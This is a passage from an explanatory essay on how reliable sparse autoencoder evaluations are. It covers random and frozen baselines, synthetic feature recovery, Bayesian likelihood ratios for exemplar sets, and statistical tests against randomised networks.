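A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In layer 12 of Gemma, the causal editing scores of full BatchTopK SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.049, so a few runs could easily fail to reveal a true gap of 0.02 or 0.03.

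*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an independent audit, gives a better estimate of the noise in the tests. It ran the same kinds of test five times on one unchanged SAE, also from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so any variation came from the test. The smallest difference that a comparison of two single runs could reliably detect was 0.035 for one-latent probing, 0.012 for five-latent probing and 0.016 for auto-interpretability. The Frozen Decoder's one-latent deficit of 0.029 is therefore too small to detect reliably from single runs, but its five-latent deficit of 0.052 is large enough. These limits are lower bounds, since retraining the SAE adds further variation.

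The one-latent question would take little effort to settle. The usual probing test covers five datasets. A newer version covers 113, and Chanin found that it could detect one-latent differences as small as 0.004.

Other parts of the audit support Korznikov and colleagues' criticism of the measures. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each and computed 34 metrics. Only seven showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Two other tests delete latents and check the effect on a classifier. At some settings, scores on these tests fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one.

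### How far can a nearly frozen vector turn?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the strongest baseline on three of the four kinds of measure, so it matters how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues introduced it to test what they call lazy training, the idea that SAEs improve mostly through small adjustments to random starting vectors. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder vectors were still close to where they had started.

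*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained from different random seeds. With limited compute, their reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between their decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries. This fits the idea that early gains in reconstruction require little similarity between the directions that different SAEs learn, though the evidence covers only the first 10% of training. Because decoder vectors may keep changing after reconstruction levels off, a plateau in reconstruction is a poor sign that an SAE has finished learning.

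Korznikov and colleagues also argue mathematically that the baseline's strong scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions. The limit of 0.8 keeps each decoder vector within about 37 degrees of its starting direction. They calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature direction lies that close to any of the 73,728 starting directions.

The bound is sound, but it concerns whether a decoder vector can point *exactly* along a feature. Partial alignment is easy. Let w be a decoder vector's starting point and y any feature direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Then the vector

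d = 0.8w + 0.6y

also has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with w, which the limit allows, and 0.6 with y. The similarity between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021, so 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above chance. Even the closest of 73,728 random vectors to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09.

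Several latents can also do together what one can't. Suppose k latents are equally active, each has turned towards y as far as the limit allows, and their starting points are at right angles to each other. Their contributions along y add up to 0.6k. Their random parts point in different directions and add up to a vector of length only 0.8√k. The cosine similarity between the total and y is therefore

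0.6k / √(0.36k² + 0.64k),

which is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the baseline with tighter limits of 0.9 and 0.95. The same calculation shows how much room each limit leaves for learning.

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest angle | Largest similarity to a perpendicular feature | Standard deviations above chance | Latents needed to reach 0.8 together |
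|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.60 | 29 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 | 21 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 15 | 17 |

Tighter limits make the baseline a stricter test, but even a limit of 0.95 permits far more alignment than chance produces. With 160 latents active on each token, 17 of them could be used for one important feature. Only the Frozen Decoder removes this freedom completely, and its explained variance and causal editing scores are much lower.

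The limit doesn't apply to the encoder, so none of this affects which passages activate a latent. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's interpretability score of 0.88 would be unsurprising even if its decoder vectors were completely fixed.

Part of the original argument still holds. Even if a feature uses the decoder vector that starts closest to it, that vector can reach a similarity of only about 0.67. Researchers who treat each decoder vector as the model's own representation of a concept would be wrong about nearly every latent in such an SAE, and they couldn't tell this from its interpretability and causal editing scores. The baseline therefore shows that good scores don't require decoder vectors to match features closely, but not that good scores are possible without learning.

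### Recovering known features

The true features of real models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They generated the activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active in each sample. They gave the SAEs matching settings, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder vector was above 0.8.

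All features were equally common in one version of the data, while their frequencies in the other ranged from about 1 in 300,000 samples to 1 in 16. The tests included TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every sample, and Matryoshka, which trains a series of nested dictionaries.

| SAE design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
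| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had an explained variance of 0.67 on the first version and 0.71 on the second, so they reconstructed the data fairly well while missing nearly all the features that generated it. When the features had unequal frequencies, the ones the SAEs found were almost all among the most common. This is good evidence that explained variance is a poor indicator of whether an SAE has found the true features.

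However, the test is hard. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and someone knows all 3,200 true directions. The score of an absent feature would still have a standard deviation of about 0.45, because the active features interfere. A threshold of 1 would then catch about 10 of the 20 features present, along with about 40 that are absent. The artificial data have one active feature for every five dimensions, while the Gemma SAEs have one active latent for every 14 (160 in 2,304 dimensions). Nobody knows how crowded Gemma's real features are, so the comparison is only suggestive.

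TopK trains for reconstruction, as BatchTopK does, and with equal frequencies it found almost every feature. This complicates the view of Korznikov and colleagues, who suspect that training for reconstruction is itself the problem because it rewards any sparse description of the data, true or not. TopK differs from BatchTopK mainly in applying its limit to each sample instead of averaging over a batch. BatchTopK's near-total failure on the same data may therefore have more to do with how that design trains than with the reconstruction objective.

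The designs ranked similarly on SynthSAEBench, a newer synthetic dataset with correlated features. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest decoder vector was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs. Allowing more active latents raised these figures to 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others. TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma, though, where the frozen baselines were about as competitive with a full TopK SAE as with a BatchTopK one.

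### Images from a fully random SAE

Korznikov and colleagues also looked at sets of example photographs, using CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text. They took existing SAEs for four of CLIP's layers and built a random counterpart for each, with the same architecture but entirely untrained weights. Each counterpart is a large set of random directions with cut-offs.

For each latent, they displayed ImageNet photographs from the top of its activation range and from the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles. This is an improvement on Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, which showed only the top. But they selected latents that were active less than 0.1% of the time. Such a latent is zero on nearly all inputs, so the percentiles must refer only to the inputs that activate it, and even the 25th percentile is within the top 0.1% of all inputs. If similar inputs cluster there, random latents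 could look consistent at all four levels.

The image sets also have no coherence scores or blind ratings, so readers must judge for themselves. The sets illustrate the problem with random directions but don't measure how often a random latent looks as good as a trained one.

### A narrower conclusion

The first version of the work, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". An accompanying summary on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". The summary also faulted the measures as too weak to tell real features from random structure.

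The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is more careful than the earlier one. It concludes that current measures are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features" and proposes the baselines as a protocol for future work. It also attributes the poor recovery of artificial features to three of the four designs, whereas the earlier abstract attributed it to SAEs in general. The latest version describes the work as a critique of SAEs, not a verdict against them.

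The change is mostly one of emphasis. The February version already had the TopK result in an appendix, and its closing discussion already said that the results were not a verdict on SAEs as a whole. The claim about measures is also much better supported than the original headline. A measure that gives similar scores to a full SAE and a restricted one can't show that the full SAE has learned what the restriction rules out. Similar scores don't settle the separate question of whether the full SAE has found the model's own features.

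No other group appears to have repeated the language-model experiments or published a formal reply. At least one other paper uses the frozen decoder, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). It applies SAEs to numerical summaries of satellite data and includes 18 runs with fixed random decoder vectors alongside 90 ordinary ones. For understanding exemplar sets, a repeat of the Frozen Encoder experiment would be more useful, ideally with interpretability scores from several layers and more than 200 latents per SAE.

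## How much should a coherent set of examples change one's mind?

A coherent set of examples is evidence for a claim only if such a set would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a latent's examples are ten passages about deadlines. If most latents in an untrained network have equally coherent sets, the ten passages are almost no evidence that training produced the pattern.

### Odds before and after

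Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. Seeing a coherent set changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a coherent set if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false).

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A researcher can't measure its second probability directly, because a claim can be false in many ways, but can estimate it as the share of latents in the matching null baseline whose sets pass the same test.

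Suppose 90% of latents pass when the claim about them is true. The table shows how a pass should change a researcher's confidence in the claim from a starting point of 50% or 10%, for three hypothetical baselines.

| Baseline latents that pass | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 1.03 | 51% | 10% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5% | 18 | 95% | 67% |

In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the ten-sentence sets for units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those drawn at random. A pattern was nearly 6 times as likely in a unit's set as in a random draw, so finding one is good evidence that the sentences were not drawn at random. It is no evidence that they came from a unit instead of a random direction, because the ratio between those two rates is 0.98.

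Most papers report average scores, which can't replace pass rates in this calculation. The abstract by Korznikov and colleagues gives average interpretability scores of 0.90 and 0.87. These resemble the 90% and 87% in the table, but they are a language model's average accuracy, not the share of latents that passed. Suppose every latent in one SAE scores 0.88, while in a second SAE 70% of latents score 1.0 and the rest score 0.6. Both average 0.88. With a pass mark of 0.8, the first SAE has a pass rate of 100% and the second 70%. Raising the pass mark to 0.9 reduces the first SAE's pass rate to 0% and leaves the second's at 70%.

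The closest thing to a pass rate in that work is the share of Frozen Encoder latents that scored above 0.7, which was about 30%. At least two-thirds of the fully trained SAE's latents must have scored above 0.7. A score above 0.7 is therefore between 2.2 and 3.3 times as likely for a latent from the trained SAE as for one from the frozen SAE, which raises a 50% probability that the latent came from the trained SAE to between 69% and 77%.

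Detecting small differences in pass rates also requires large samples. A researcher would need about 1,800 latents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 87% at the usual 5% significance level. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 per SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200.

All of this assumes the researcher picked the latent without looking at its examples. If someone reads 100 exemplar sets and publishes the best one, it should be compared with the best of 100 baseline sets. Even if only 1% of baseline latents pass, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 will. A single impressive latent from a dictionary of 73,728 is therefore very weak evidence unless the researcher explains how they found it.

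### Which baseline for which claim?

The latent discussed earlier has ten top passages that are all about deadlines. If the claim is only that it is active on deadlines, the main risk is that the theme arose by chance. The right comparison is with passages drawn at random, or with noise embeddings if a language model does the judging. A random direction is not a null for this claim, because it does respond to whatever its top passages share. The researcher also needs evidence from passages outside the top ten.

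Showing that training produced the pattern requires a comparison with an untrained network, and the conclusion can depend on which parts of that network are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with Pythia-160M's activations for place names. A linear model could predict latitude and longitude from the trained embeddings alone with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. When the researchers randomised all the layers above the embeddings, the R² at the last layer was still about 0.38. The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones at that point, but anyone who had compared the trained network only with one whose embeddings were also random would have credited the layers with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

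A set of examples cannot establish that later layers use the latent, whatever baseline it is compared with. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* grades claims about features on six levels, from the feature being present in the activations to it explaining the network's computation. A classifier that reads a concept from the activations supports a claim near the bottom, but researchers must change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour to support one near the top.

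### Checks, from cheap to expensive

Blind mixing is a good first check because it gives the pass rates for both real and baseline exemplar sets. The researcher shuffles the two kinds together, in the same format, and judges decide which sets have a theme without knowing where any came from. This catches readers who see themes everywhere and researchers who are more generous to their own latents. It needs at least two judges, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators disagreed about 38% of the randomly drawn sets. If the judge is a language model, the prompt shouldn't imply that the passages have something in common.

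Even if a set passes, its theme may hold only for the top-ranked examples. The researcher can check by adding examples from the whole activation range, down to the weakest that still activate the latent. On one of the two tasks in Shen's experiment with clinical-trial plans, this raised the likelihood ratio from 2.3 to about 6, which would raise a 50% prior to 86% instead of 70%. Offert similarly recommends visualising a network's internal state with many images rather than a single one.

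A researcher can't tell from one dataset, however many examples it provides, whether a theme comes from the latent or from the dataset. Because of cases like unit 221 in BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every hypothesis on several datasets. The second dataset should differ in genre, because another sample of the same web text would probably repeat the theme. If the theme changes, the researcher can still describe what the latent does on the first dataset.

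Near-miss negatives are passages that fit the explanation, or nearly fit it, but don't activate the latent. They expose explanations that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so a test that uses only those pictures can't distinguish "animal" from "pet". The test also needs near misses, which here are the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

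Randomly chosen inactive passages are a poor test of an explanation when the latent is rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 1,000, and its explanation covers those passages but also wrongly covers another one in 1,000. A test with 50 random inactive passages has a 95% chance of including none of the wrongly covered ones, so the explanation will usually get a perfect score even though the latent is inactive on half the passages it covers. Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability test used 50 such passages per latent.

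Token entropy identifies latents that respond to a single word, and an untrained network can produce such latents. It is most useful together with the auto-interpretability score. Among Heap and colleagues' published latents from Pythia-6.9B, four of the trained model's 16 had both an entropy above 0.4 and a fuzzing score above 0.8, while none of the 48 from untrained versions did. The true rate for untrained versions could still be as high as 6%, so the likelihood ratio for passing both thresholds is at least about 4 if the trained model's 25% is accurate. That is much higher than the ratio from average scores. But the trained sample is very small, and the thresholds were chosen by looking at the same data, so the ratio needs to be confirmed on new latents. Low entropy also isn't enough to dismiss a latent, as EleutherAI's "stop" feature shows.

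A researcher who fixes the concept in advance can't invent an explanation to suit the examples. The researcher writes a definition, has people or a model use it to label new passages, and measures how well the latent matches the labels. The researcher also searches the baseline in the same way. The definition should describe something that can't be identified from a single token.

Finally, an intervention tests whether the network uses the latent. The researcher predicts an effect, changes the latent's value and measures the output. A strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so the researcher needs to compare the result with the effect of same-sized changes along random directions, or to other latents that are about equally active. A baseline can do well even on a precise editing test, as the Soft-Frozen Decoder did in layer 12 of Gemma.

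An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes experiments in which removing a component left a model's behaviour unchanged because other parts compensated, so a model may normally use a component even if removing it changes nothing. It also cites work in which causal methods produced explanations for random networks.

### One latent, worked through

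In this invented example, a latent in layer 20 of a trained model has ten top passages about project deadlines.

| Check | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Blind mixing | Judges find a theme. They also find one in 30% of sets from random directions and 87% from a re-randomized model | The examples favour this latent over a random direction, but hardly bear on training |
| Whole range | Weak activations include appointments and opening dates | "Deadlines" describes only the strong activations |
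| Second dataset | In novels, the top passages contain "before dawn" and "by nightfall" | The theme is time limits, not project management |
| Near misses | The latent is active on 4 of 50 birthdays and none of 50 uses of "by" before an author's name | Neither a date nor the word "by" is usually enough |
| Token entropy | Activation spreads over "by", "before", "until", "due" and the days of the week | No single token explains the set |
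| Fixed concept | The latent identifies new passages that set a time limit with an F1 of 0.70. The best latent in the re-randomized model gets 0.35 | Training probably contributed |
| Intervention | Setting the latent to zero makes "late" and "urgent" less likely, by more than removing any of 100 comparable latents does | Later layers use the latent, at least in the prompts tested |

The researcher formed the concept after reading the top ten but before testing it on new passages. That is acceptable as long as the researcher didn't use the new passages to write the definition. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained model, because the researcher tested one of its latents but searched the re-randomized model for the best one.

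Suppose the researcher initially thought there was a 25% chance that training had produced a latent for time limits. If 90% of such latents have coherent sets, compared with 87% in the re-randomized model, finding that the top ten passages are coherent raises this chance to only 26%. Suppose also that, among latents with coherent sets, 60% of those for learned concepts reach an F1 of 0.70, while a search of a re-randomized model finds one that good only 5% of the time. Finding a latent that reaches this F1 then has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the chance to 81%.

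Multiplying the two ratios is valid only because the 60% and 5% refer to cases that already passed the first check. The checks overlap, since a latent with a clear theme in its top ten is more likely to match a definition based on that theme. Using pass rates measured separately for each check would count some of the evidence twice.

### Checking a whole SAE

Researchers who propose a new SAE design make a broader claim than someone who describes one latent. Korznikov and colleagues recommend a four-step protocol for anyone who uses standard scores to argue that a design learns meaningful features:

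1. Train all three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, on the same data and with the same settings. Use covariance-matched random vectors for the Frozen Decoder and equally likely directions for the other two.
2. Evaluate the new SAE and the baselines on every measure used to support the claim.
3. Repeat with several random seeds where possible, to see whether the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each measure separately instead of reducing the results to one pass or fail.

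The protocol roughly quadruples training time, adding about 36 hours on one graphics processor per seed for an SAE like theirs. Reading the gaps separately is good advice, because the baselines differ in which parts they leave random. If a new SAE beats the Frozen Encoder on interpretability, learning when to activate each latent helps. A tie with the Frozen Decoder on the same measure means much less, because that baseline's encoder is trained.

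The protocol doesn't specify by how much an SAE should beat the three baselines, and it leaves out untrained networks. An SAE could beat all three baselines with latents for individual words that would also appear in an untrained model. Researchers who want to claim that an SAE design finds learned concepts need to compare it with both the baselines and results from an untrained model.

### Findings as statistical tests

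*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an interpretability finding is an estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty and a test against an explicit alternative. Its basic test starts with a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a fuzzing score. The researcher runs the complete analysis on the trained network and on B randomised ones, then calculates

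p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

If four of 100 randomised networks do at least as well as the trained network, p is (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.05. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of draws. The complete analysis includes any search for the best latent, so the baseline gets the same number of tries.

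The paper demonstrates the test on linear classifiers trained on BERT's activations. Classifiers that tell positive from negative film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only classifiers trained on the middle layers were significantly better than those trained on the randomised copies.

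The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech. As the paper points out, much of that information is present in the token embeddings and survives random layers. The comparison with guessing measures how much information is there in total. The difference between the trained and randomised networks measures what the trained layers add, so only this difference bears on whether training made the layers compute anything.

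A p-value also covers only half of the likelihood ratio, because it measures how often the baseline does as well but not how often a true claim would. If a result appears in 1% of randomised networks and in 2% of the cases where the claim is true, the p-value is 0.01 but the likelihood ratio is only 2. Testing many latents is also a problem, because at a threshold of 0.05, a dictionary of 73,728 latents would produce about 3,700 false positives even if none of the claims were true.

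Significance tests also can't settle which of several explanations is right when all of them fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents this as the field's deeper problem. For example, "surnames" and "surnames of actors" both fit the five published passages for one of Pythia's latents, and a hundred randomised networks wouldn't help to choose between them. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, and stating whether the claim is about describing, predicting or causing the network's behaviour. For an exemplar set, the practical solution is to find passages for which the explanations make different predictions, such as one containing politicians' surnames.

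The test also depends on a good statistic. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* examines 18 measures of how well a concept matches a neuron. It doubles the set of inputs labeled with a correct concept by adding random ones, and separately deletes a random half of the correct labels, which makes the concept too narrow. A measure passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons under both changes.

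Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed both. Precision did not detect concepts that were too narrow. AUROC did not detect concepts that were too broad, and neither did correlation when half of the sample came from top activations. These failures occurred mainly because many concepts are rare. If a latent is active on one input in 1,000, a concept twice as broad as it should be still has an accuracy of 0.999 and an AUROC of 0.9995, while its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

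The paper also tested the measures on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Ordinary correlation averaged 0.88, and the version in which half the examples are top activations averaged 0.66, on a scale where 1 means every correct explanation outranks every wrong one. A good measure must pass the two tests, but passing them is not enough, since cosine similarity passed despite being very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

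These results count against many published auto-interpretability scores, which are accuracies or AUROCs on samples with far more active passages than ordinary text has. Switching to F1 doesn't help unless the sample also changes. But an unbiased sample has to be large. For a latent that is active on one passage in 1,000, a model would have to judge about 50,000 passages to get 50 active ones. Using near-miss negatives can reveal the same errors with fewer judgments, but the resulting score no longer estimates how well the explanation would do on ordinary text.

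### Is a random network the right comparison?

Researchers also use exemplar sets to decide what to test next, and weak evidence can be good enough for that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework for this reason. Suppose one latent in ten has the property of interest, and a researcher has time to test 20. If she picks them at random, she will find two with the property on average. If she picks only latents with coherent sets, she will find five on average when 90% of latents with the property and 30% of those without it have coherent sets, but still only about two when the 30% is 87%. Examples can therefore save a lot of work even when they are weak evidence, but how much they save depends on the same likelihood ratio.

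An untrained network may be too weak a baseline. Few people doubt that training changes a network, so beating a random one may show little about the specific claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this correction a low bar. If a researcher claims that a particular block of layers computes a concept, randomising only that block is a stricter test, because it keeps everything learned elsewhere. For a claim about late training, a half-trained checkpoint is stricter still, since it already has most of the simple features.

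An untrained network can also be too hard to beat on auto-interpretability scores, because latents that each respond to a single word are easy to explain. This is a good reason to change the measure rather than drop the baseline.

A third objection is that a random network may still do some simple computation, which an SAE could describe faithfully, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with the dead salmon is misleading here because the salmon's brain did not respond to the photographs at all, while an untrained network responds to every word in its input. The noise control is a closer equivalent of the salmon for the claim that a latent responds to some pattern in the text.

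For the claim that training produced the pattern, the untrained network's simple computation is exactly what a researcher needs to subtract.
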